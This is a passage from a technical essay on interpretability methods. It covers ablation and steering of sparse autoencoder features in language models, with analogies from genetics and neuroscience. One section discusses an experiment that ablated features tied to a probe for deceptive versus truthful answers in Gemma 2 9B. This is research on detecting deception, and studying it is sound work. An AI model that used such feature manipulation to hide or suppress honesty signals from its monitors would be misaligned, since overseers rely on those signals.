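Mishra's method could explain this. To remove a feature, Mishra set its activation to zero, decoded the remaining features, put the result into the model and compared the forecasts with those of the original model. The paper doesn't describe a run with the SAE in place and every feature kept, so each of the 392 results seems to include the effect of swapping in the SAE. If that swap alone worsens the forecasts by about 2.37 in the final block, and the features there do almost nothing, then removing any one feature will show a loss of about 2.37, and removing more will add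 almost nothing.

The figures for joint removal support this reading. Mishra took the first measurement in each sequence after one removal, so the SAE was already in place. In the longer run, the unmodified model's error would have been about $3.59 - 2.37 = 1.22$. The three shorter runs also start from very different errors (7.05, 2.61 and 3.62). If they had started from the unmodified model, these errors should have been about the same, because the same model was forecasting the same kind of data.

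Mishra suggests instead that the final block contains features useful for other kinds of data, so removing them adapts the model to this data set. That could explain why removing the features together lowered the error from 3.62 to 2.73 in the shorter run, but not why removing each one alone did harm. Redundancy between the features wouldn't explain this either, because removing one would then do little harm and removing them together would do more.

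The swap can't explain everything in the other two blocks. Removing the features together raised the error far above its starting point in those blocks, so at least some of the features affect the forecasts. The largest effects of single features are less certain. In the final block, the largest was 11.65 in the shorter run but 2.44 in the longer one, which used four times as much data and twice as many forecasts for each series. If the longer run included the same 64 features, most of the 11.65 was noise. The 38.61 in the middle block also comes from a shorter run, and Mishra describes the shorter runs as statistically limited.

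All of this is an inference from the published figures. Running Chronos with the SAE inserted at each block in turn, and no features removed, would show how much of the harm came from replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

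## What ablation experiments have found

Before SAEs, researchers asked the same question about single units in image classifiers. A unit is a neuron or, in networks that scan images, a filter that detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Many units respond mostly to one kind of image, such as cats, so it was natural to assume that a network needed those units most.

### Selective units in image networks

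Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They scored each unit by

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images.

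In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network that classifies photographs into ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. DeepMind (2018), where the researchers worked, reported that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty for the same conclusion.

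Ablation gives different results when the damage is measured one class at a time. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled each unit by comparing the parts of images where it fired strongly with the positions of objects and materials. The four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

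Removing those four units lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept only the top 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. They ranked the units on training images and measured these effects on separate ones, so the results don't just reflect a lucky choice of units. In a second network, which generates pictures of churches, removing 20 units for trees eliminated more than half of the tree area.

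The two studies are compatible. If a network with 365 equally common classes can no longer recognize one of them, its overall accuracy falls by at most about 0.3 percentage points. A unit can therefore be essential to one class and have little effect on overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) raised this objection to Morcos and colleagues, and found that selectivity predicts a unit's importance to specific classes reasonably well. The objection is weaker for the network with ten classes, where losing one class could lower accuracy by up to 10 points.

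Removing units one at a time may also hide their importance. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues matched Morcos's findings for single units, but its results from removing several units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Classifiers perform well when their training discourages selective units, but a network that already has such units may still depend on them.

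In language models, selecting units by what they respond to has identified units that affect performance. EPFL's *The LLM Language Network* used a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, selecting units that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words. Removing even a fraction of these units significantly reduced performance on several language benchmarks.

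### Features that matter to a task

The strongest evidence for SAE features comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemma 2 2B on four tasks that depend on information in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each of several sets of words, such as "find" for the set "produce" and "smell". The model then sees a list that contains one of the sets among other words, and has to output that set's label. The researchers kept only examples that the model got right, so its accuracy before any ablation was 100%.

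For each task, researchers selected every feature that fired at the last token of the prompt on at least 90% of examples, and did so consistently across different prompts. One SAE had nine such features for the labelling task. Removing all nine at the last token cut accuracy to 18.4%. As controls, the researchers removed 20 other sets of nine features that fired about as often and as strongly, one set at a time, and accuracy averaged 93.6%. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back each time, so that error can't explain the drop.

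They repeated this for every task with three types of SAE at the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. The ReLU SAE is the standard design, and the other two directly limit how many features are active. Each cell below gives the accuracy after removing the selected features, followed by the average for the controls.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a pattern | 95.7%, 98.3% | 65.1%, 95.7% | 64.3%, 95.8% |
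| Give the label for a set of words | 76.5%, 93.4% | 18.4%, 93.6% | 19.9%, 94.7% |
| Apply a rule about made-up words | 71.3%, 94.4% | 47.1%, 95.7% | 17.9%, 92.1% |
| Translate a word | 89.9%, 98.7% | 72.9%, 98.2% | 66.0%, 97.5% |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 cases, though by less than 3 points in one. The choice of SAE made a large difference. For the rule about made-up words, removing 78 features of the ReLU SAE did much less damage than removing 20 features of the Matryoshka SAE.

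These results support the idea that features active throughout a task tend to matter to it. But ablating the controls had little effect, even though they fired at similar rates and strengths, so activity alone isn't enough to make a feature matter. The match must have been imperfect, however, because every feature that met the 90% rule was in the selected set. The controls must therefore have fired less consistently on the task, which may account for some of the difference in effect.

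### Features chosen by their weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, selected features without looking at their activations at all. Their method relies on the fact that every layer only adds to the residual stream, so a feature's contribution can reach the final scores directly. If later layers don't react to the feature, and ignoring a rescaling step before the output, removing it changes the logit of token $t$ by

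$$\Delta z_t \approx -f_i \,(d_i \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the part of the model's last grid that scores token $t$. The product $d_i \cdot u_t$ depends only on weights, so it shows which tokens a feature would promote if it fired.

Liu and Deng looked for features that promote a small and coherent group of tokens, such as a feature in Gemma 2 9B that promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". They tested 100 such features per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed each feature on the text where it fired most strongly and measured the logit of the token it promotes most. Each control was a feature of matched size from the same layer that fired at the same position but didn't promote a coherent group.

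Across 16 tests, ablating the selected features changed the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. The selected feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. These results are close to a best case, because the researchers chose features that point at a token, measured that same token, and used the text with the strongest activation. Only about a quarter of features in the Gemma 2 SAEs met the selection criteria.

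The remaining features may still have other effects. Liu and Deng also identified features whose directions should influence attention in the next layer. Removing a feature that affects where a position's attention goes changed that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control. For features that affect how much attention a position receives, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. A researcher who measured only the logits of related words could easily miss these effects.

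### Strength of activation

If active features matter, those that fire strongly should usually matter more than those that fire weakly. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activation strength and the KL divergence after its removal. The experiment covered 57 active features in Pythia-410M and 303 removals, each of one feature in one context.

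Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because removing a strongly active feature takes more out of the model. For a small change $\delta$ to the vector $x$, the divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T} G\, \delta$, where the grid $G$ describes how sensitive the model's output is to changes in each direction. Removing a feature means that $\delta = -f_i d_i$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, f_i^2 \,\big(d_i^{\mathsf T} G\, d_i\big)$$

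Doubling the activation quadruples the divergence if nothing else changes. The bracketed term is the output's sensitivity to that feature's direction. When Picozzi used the whole formula instead of activation alone, the correlation rose to 0.997.

The study doesn't compare active features with features that have no function. Its measure covers changes to every possible next token, including changes unrelated to the feature's label. Some of the correlation may come from the same feature firing at different strengths in different texts. Still, strong activation is a reasonable guide to which features will change the output most when ablated.

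### Single-token features

Single-token features, which fire on one word and its variants, are the easiest to label. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need them. They used seven combinations of model and sparse autoencoder (SAE), with 208 layers in total. In each layer, they removed one single-token feature at a time wherever it fired in a large sample of web text, and measured the average change in the logit of that feature's token. The controls were random features of other kinds from the same SAE, with average activations between half and twice that of the single-token feature.

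In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls, after a correction for the number of tests. But most of the effects were small. This table covers the five largest categories among 26,594 features.

| Type of token | Features | Average change in logit | Logit moved by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
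| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | 9% |

If a token's logit falls by 0.1 and the other logits stay the same, its odds fall by about 10%. Only 13% of the features for content nouns, by far the largest group, had an effect at least that large. A test with thousands of measurements can detect a difference that hardly changes what the model writes.

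The measure may also understate these features' importance. When a feature fires on "river", the model is predicting the next word, which is rarely "river" again. The feature could have a large effect on the logit of "bank" without changing the logit of "river" much. The 13% figure therefore shows that few of these features do much to promote their own word, but it doesn't measure their effect on other words.

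The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. With one set of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average change in the logit was −0.020 in the first quarter of layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early features disturbed the layers that followed more than removing late features did.

The results also depend on who trained the SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, Cho and colleagues found a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope, Google's public set of SAEs, and in 18 of 25 layers with another set. They also measured how highly the feature's token still ranked in the altered vector, before any later layer processed it. For LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98% of features, compared with 62 to 71% for GemmaScope on the Gemma 2 models.

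Cho and colleagues suspect that differences in SAE training explain this gap. But they tested LlamaScope on Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model, and GemmaScope on Gemma models, so the gap could come from the models instead. The comparison within Gemma 3 1B is better evidence that the SAE matters. Removing a feature can also have an effect even when the token's rank stays the same. In a separate check on 2,872 LlamaScope features, removal moved the token's final logit by more than 0.1 for 70% of them.

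### Readable and used information

Probes can pick out information that a model doesn't use. *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that probes rank highly selective units as the most important in a network. Yet removing those units caused only small losses in performance, and only in some cases.

In their experiment on deceptive answers, Tiwari and colleagues examined this gap with a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. If $w$ is the list of the probe's weights, then, apart from a constant, the SAE splits the probe's score into contributions from features:

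$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w \cdot d_i)$$

The researchers ranked features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe. They ranked them again using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed sets of 16 features and recorded how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's score moved.

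| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something along that direction. Removing the features most closely aligned with it had only about a third of that effect. Some of these features may hardly fire on these statements, which alignment doesn't measure. Choosing features by a measure that included activation nearly tripled the number of flips, so in this experiment activation helped identify features that affect answers when combined with the probe's weights.

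In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features that were high on both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model didn't become more honest. It would be wrong to call these features the model's mechanism for deception when a simpler reading is that they push it towards saying "True". The main results come from one probe and one layer of one model.

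### Features that survive pruning

Pruning sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on three small models before and after pruning and matched their features by direction. To see whether the features that survive pruning are the ones the model needs most, they compared the effects of removing each of the 100 best-preserved and 100 worst-preserved features on its own over 64 passages.

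In Gemma 3 1B, the average KL divergence after ablation was 0.695 nats for the best-preserved features and 0.696 nats for the worst-preserved. The two groups differed by at most 1.2% in all three models, both before and after pruning. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its importance.

Their method probably can't show this because, as in the Chronos study, the measured effect includes the effect of replacing the model's activity with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAEs for Gemma 3 1B failed to reproduce about 37% of the variation in that activity, so this replacement alone could change the output a great deal. Only 64 of their 9,216 features are active at any token, so removing a typical feature would usually do nothing. Yet the average divergence is about six times what Tiwari and colleagues measured after removing 16 influential features at once.

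The near-equality of the two groups is also suspicious because the best-preserved group probably contained more of the rare features, which have fewer chances to affect the output. After 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights were pruned with the gentler of the two methods, 85% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 35% of the most common fifth. The two groups would be expected to give nearly identical results if nearly all of the 0.695 came from the swap. Without a measurement of the swap alone, the experiment isn't evidence for or against active features.

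### Why the results differ

The largest effects came from features that fired throughout a task or whose weights pointed at the token being measured. Single-token features had clear meanings but did not necessarily have a large effect on the chosen logit. All these experiments removed active features, so they provide no evidence about features that fail to fire when they should. The formulas above suggest choosing which active features to test first by combining each feature's activation with an estimate of how strongly the output responds to its direction.

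Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text where it fired most strongly, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all the places where it fired. An average can hide a large effect that occurs in only a few places. If removing a feature lowers a logit by 2 in 4% of the places where it fires and has no effect in the rest, the average drop is only 0.08.

The effect of removing a feature can also change direction. Hoang and colleagues rarely saw the same pattern of logit changes when they removed a feature in different contexts. This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, because the word it promotes depends on the prompt. Its average effect on any one word could be close to zero even if the model can't copy without it. Features tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects, though these usually still involved several directions.

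When several features support the same answer, removing one may have little effect while removing all of them has a large one. Removing the nine features in the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, but that doesn't mean each contributes about 9 points. Hoang and colleagues say their result doesn't show that each feature is necessary.

Removing more features doesn't always have a larger effect. Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the features that the probe's ranking and the gradient ranking had in common. The share of flipped answers reached 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The last 30 had been pushing the model's answers in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier effect. Testing only the full set would have missed most of what the first 96 features do.

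## When ablation shows no effect

If removing a feature changes nothing, the simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use it, but there are others. Something else in the model may carry the same information, later layers may make up for the loss, or the feature may be unnecessary or even inactive on the test texts.

Biologists ran into this problem with some of the most conserved DNA. The human genome has 481 ultraconserved elements, stretches of at least 200 bases that are identical in humans, mice and rats. *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice* (Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues, 2007) describes four lines of mice, each bred to lack a different element. The four elements were chosen because they act as enhancers and lie near genes whose loss causes serious defects. All four lines were fertile and grew normally. Graur and colleagues counted 2.4 million bases of mouse DNA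 as junk after a similar result, and by that test these four elements would be junk too.

Later experiments found that such elements do matter. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018) describes a study in which researchers deleted, singly and in pairs, four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*, a gene needed for brain development. The mice again survived and could breed, but nearly all the deletions caused neurological or growth defects. Some mice weighed up to 15% less than normal, and some had 62% fewer of one type of neuron.

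### Duplicates

Suppose features A and B both tell a later layer that a text is about green, and the layer needs only one of them. Removing either does nothing, while removing both ruins the answer. If $\Delta$ is the damage from a removal, the sign of a duplicate is that the interaction

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

is positive. It is zero if the two effects simply add up, and negative if the layer needs both features at once, because removing the second then does no further harm.

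Researchers should calculate the interaction between two features from logits, not accuracy. Suppose the right answer leads by 2.0 logits and each feature contributes 1.2 to that lead. Removing one feature leaves the answer right, and removing both makes it wrong. The features would look like duplicates if we measured only accuracy, but their effects on the logits are additive.

Enhancers often back each other up. Elnitski and Ovcharenko report that deleting pairs of limb enhancers in mice changed the skeleton, sometimes adding extra digits, while deleting one at a time did not. The same research found more than 1,000 genes with at least five enhancers whose activity overlaps. *Shadow Enhancers Are Pervasive Features of Developmental Regulatory Networks* (Cannavò, Khoueiry and colleagues, 2016) reports more than 1,000 predicted backup enhancers in a single developing fruit fly tissue. Brain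 regions can also back each other up. According to *Methods matter*, a review of methods for disabling brain regions, permanent damage to either of two areas that control eye movements has only temporary effects, but damage to both has lasting effects.

The best-studied case in a language model involves three attention heads that help GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the 2.57-logit lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits. Earlier research had identified eight other heads as backups. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

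The reconstruction error can also contain a duplicate of an SAE feature, and ablating the feature leaves that duplicate in place. In the made-up example, subtracting the "green" feature's contribution still left part of $x$ along the "green" direction. If the information is still readable right after the ablation, before any later layer has run, that is a sign of either sort of duplicate. In LlamaScope, for example, the token ranks hardly changed.

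### Compensation by later layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a seven-billion-weight language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For attention layers in the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a model during training, which other researchers had suspected was the cause.

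Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit if the outputs of later components stay the same. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, compensation is 0.3. The amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

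Some compensation comes from simple rescaling. Before calculating the logits, a model divides its final vector by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a part usually shortens the vector, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger. If $\Delta D$ is the change in direct effect and no other part reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

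If a logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Rescaling matters less for the difference between two logits when that difference is small. If the right answer leads by 1.0 and the feature contributes 0.5 of this, the lead falls by 0.49 with the same ratio.

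Later parts of a model may also have been counteracting the removed part before the ablation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Here ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, which was also 0.3 in the intact model. Ablation is misleading when a backup switches on only after the removal, because the intact model was relying on the removed part.

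Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish these explanations by turning a signal down gradually. They studied four models judging whether statements were true, in each of which one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. As the researchers weakened those neurons' signal, 68 of the 81 later parts they tested changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of these moved in the opposite direction to the signal. A backup that switches on should have stayed flat and then risen. The results therefore favour standing opposition, at least on this task and among parts chosen because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The researchers also found this pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's task with names.

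Neighbouring layers often seem to oppose each other in normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. A feature in the cancelled part could be active and readable and still have almost no effect on the output, so some null results are probably correct.

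Opposition accounts for only some compensation. When researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits of its lead. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes 0.51 of this to larger contributions from other parts of the model, and the rest to rescaling and to heads suppressing the answer less than they normally do. None of these experiments removed SAE features, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether models compensate for removed features in the same way.

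Brains can also recover more slowly. Zebra finches lose their song when a brain region is suddenly silenced, but regain it after the region is permanently damaged. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that a second region, which controls song, recovered within days of the damage, as the song did. They think the second region can produce the song by itself once it has adjusted. A language model can't adjust in this way during an ablation because its weights don't change. It could if researchers trained it further after removing the feature, but they would then be measuring whether the model can learn to do without the feature, not whether it was using it.

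### Texts that don't need the feature

Anthropic's Feature A had no effect on the answer about grass but changed the hex code for green. Many yeast genes can likewise seem unnecessary until they are tested under other conditions. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that cells can survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 of them. But *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* reports that researchers grew the deletion strains under more than a thousand chemical treatments and concluded that 97% of genes were needed for the best growth in at least one condition.

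The 97% figure counts any measurable slowing of growth, and with so many conditions a gene has many chances to show one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly every gene is important. Still, a researcher who tested only standard laboratory conditions would have missed most of these effects.

### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE may have no single feature for a concept. A large dictionary can split "colour" into separate features for green, red, blue and so on. Removing the "green" feature then affects only texts about green, so its average effect across texts about colour could be close to zero. Removing all the colour features together would have a much larger effect.

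Absorption is a related problem in which a general feature fails to fire on some of the texts it should cover. The penalty on activity can cause this. Let $c$ be a direction for colour and $g$ a direction for what is specific to green, both of length 1 and at right angles. A text about green has the vector $c + g$. An SAE can copy this vector with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total of 2. It can also use one feature with the direction $(c+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both copies are equally good, but the single feature has a lower penalty, so training favours it. The "colour" feature then does not fire on texts about green, and removing it has no effect on those texts.

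Chanin et al. (2024) found absorption in SAEs for real language models. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE didn't solve absorption. The sign of it is a feature with zero activation on texts that clearly fit its label.

### An audit of features that never fire

Researchers often judge whether an SAE has found a known concept by looking for a feature with a similar direction. In July 2026, Bal tested whether such features fire when the concept is present. Bal trained a small model to compress 32 artificial concepts into 8 numbers, and the model represented 22 of the concepts well. Bal then trained two SAEs with 128 features each. The better one kept the 4 largest activations for each input, and the poorer one kept 13.

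For each of the 22 concepts, Bal picked the feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity and fed in 500 inputs that contained only that concept. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features never fired, compared with 2 in the good SAE. Bal calls these features causally inert because ablating them does nothing.

In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) were inert, but only one of those 17 passed the standard threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.90. The figure is incorrectly described in the paper's abstract, as "up to 77%" of the features that passed. Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter control over the computation, and the resulting SAEs had different weights.

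| Second run | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Matches that passed the bar | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Passed but never fired | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |

17% is a fairer estimate than 77% of how often a good-looking match is silent, but it comes from a few features in one SAE. One borderline feature passed or failed depending on the computer's operating system.

In the first run, most of the silent features in the poor SAE had lost out to other features for the 13 places. The silent features in the good SAE had a different cause. The small model had put some pairs of concepts in opposite directions, so that one was at $d$ and the other at $-d$. The SAE learned one feature for both, with direction $d$. Its activation is roughly

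$$f = \max(0,\; d \cdot x)$$

which is positive for the first concept and zero for the second. Since Bal ignored the sign of the similarity, the feature counted as a near-perfect match for both.

Such a feature is useless for monitoring the second concept, because its activation is zero whether or not the concept is present. It still works for steering, because subtracting $d$ from $x$ moves $x$ towards the second concept. For one of these features, steering in the negative direction changed the intended concept 310 times as much as the other concepts on average, although ablation had no effect on the intended concept.

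All five silent features in the table belonged to opposite pairs. A matching rule that required the same sign would have rejected all five, so the second run is mostly evidence of a flaw in the matching rule and doesn't show that SAEs are full of idle features.

Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each with eight prompts that contained it and eight that didn't. Even with the threshold for a match lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching feature, and 1 of these 7 features never fired. With so few features, the true rate of silent features could be anywhere from below 1% to about 58%. Bal recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so the silent feature may have fired on earlier tokens. The estimated concept directions may also have been poor, since a single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and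 law.

### Following up a null result

A researcher should first check that the feature was active on the test texts, which takes only one ordinary run. If it was, the next step is to remove it together with other features that might do the same thing, such as those with similar labels or directions. Testing every pair is impractical, because a dictionary of 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs. Gong and colleagues' method needs far fewer tests. They remove a chosen set of parts $S$ and then measure how much the effect of removing each other part $u$ has grown:

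$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S$$

In GPT-2 small, the method Gong and colleagues tested ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads they removed. The method should also work for SAE features, though they tested it only on heads.

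The researcher should then repeat the ablation in other contexts, including different tasks and prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. Elnitski and Ovcharenko describe a similar approach in which deleting limb enhancers had larger effects in mice that had already lost one copy of the gene those enhancers control. Each extra context adds another chance of a false positive, so the results need the same correction as tests of many features.

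Measuring later layers can reveal an effect that disappears before the output. In mice, deleting enhancers of the gene *Gremlin1* can cut its RNA in developing limbs by about 80% and still leave five digits on each foot, according to *Spatial regulation by multiple Gremlin1 enhancers provides digit development with cis-regulatory robustness*. Counting digits alone would miss the change. In a language model, the researcher can measure how far each later layer's activity departs from normal. Repeating the ablation with the later layers held at their original outputs gives the feature's direct effect. If this is much larger than the total effect, that is a sign of compensation. Rushing and Nanda suggest also keeping the rescaling factor fixed. Random changes of the same size are a useful control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used them to show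 that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed part had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

If there is still no effect, the researcher should report the smallest one that the test would probably have detected. For an average over $n$ independent texts, where the effect has a standard deviation of $s$, this is about

$$\delta \approx \frac{2.8\, s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and 100 texts, the test would probably detect an average change of 0.14 logits. Detecting a change of 0.05 would take 784 texts.

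The first experiments on ultraconserved DNA show why this figure is needed. Among mice that lacked one of the elements, 2 of 102 had only one kidney, compared with none of 30 normal mice. But if 2% of normal mice had this defect, a group of 30 would include no cases about 55% of the time, so the comparison couldn't show whether the deletion was responsible. Ahituv and colleagues also followed 16 mice from each line for 25 weeks, and none died. If a deletion killed one mouse in ten over that period, a group of 16 would still have no deaths about 19% of the time.

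## When steering shows an effect the feature does not normally have

Steering can find features that ablation misses because another feature has the same effect. Ablating one of the two may change nothing, but steering either one up on a text where neither fires can produce the full effect.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3, a Google model, represents who is speaking: the default assistant, a role-play persona such as a dog, or a character in a story. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it, so they relied on steering. They suggest that removal had little effect because the SAE splits a concept among several features and the model can recover the same information from other tokens.

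They steered each feature up and down by twice its highest activation in their data. For each of 12 prompts and each direction, they generated one text at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and two at temperature 1, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. This gave 72 texts per feature, in six groups of 12. They kept a feature only if, in at least two groups, a language model judged that at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the feature's effect, so a single chance result wasn't enough.

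For some features, the steering effect fits the normal activity. One feature fires in nearly every assistant and role-play sample, and steering it up makes personas validate and comfort the user. Another fires at the start of every story and hardly anywhere else, but steering it up makes the model describe how to write a story or play a character, often instead of doing so. Danilov and colleagues describe the assistant as silent in stories, so this feature seems to fire there without producing the effect seen under steering.

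### Reporter assays

Steering shows that adding a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour that way. Reporter assays have the same limitation, because they test a DNA fragment outside its usual place in the genome. A fragment that activates the test gene may normally lie in tightly packed chromatin, or far from any gene it could affect.

A reporter assay can also give a positive result for DNA with no function, as it did for most of the 1,300 random sequences in the early test. Steering similarly takes a feature out of its usual surroundings, activating it in texts where it doesn't normally fire and at strengths it doesn't normally reach. Steering can have an effect even with a feature that never fires on its own.

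### Unusual strengths

The steering in the persona study went well outside the features' normal range. Steering up raises a feature already at its peak to three times that peak, and steering down pushes an inactive feature to minus twice its peak, although an SAE activation is never negative. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the model in unusual states, and say they chose the strengths to make effects easy to judge.

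They also tested weaker steering, at a quarter and a half of a typical peak, on features that make writing more literary. At full strength, steering these features down had brought back the assistant's manner. At the weaker strengths, steering still moved the model's internal activity between its assistant and role-play states in the expected direction. Each feature's effect, measured at the layer where it was largest, exceeded the expected effect of a random SAE feature by 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that the result comes only from extreme strengths, but the test did not measure what the model wrote.

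The strength of steering can also change the kind of effect it has. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a Gemma 2 feature whose label refers to disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained such a disclaimer, and the model spoke as "we" in 5.6% of them. Steering the feature down by about a quarter of the average length of the model's activity vector reduced disclaimers to 61.1%, and the model spoke as "we" in every answer. The text was as coherent as before. Someone who tested only one strength could therefore describe this direction quite differently depending on which strength they chose.

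### Pathways that are normally unused

An intervention can also work through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They used patching along a direction, which measures how far the model's activity extends along that direction on two inputs, then shifts the activity on the first input to match the second. Like steering, this adds a multiple of the direction, but the amount depends on the second input.

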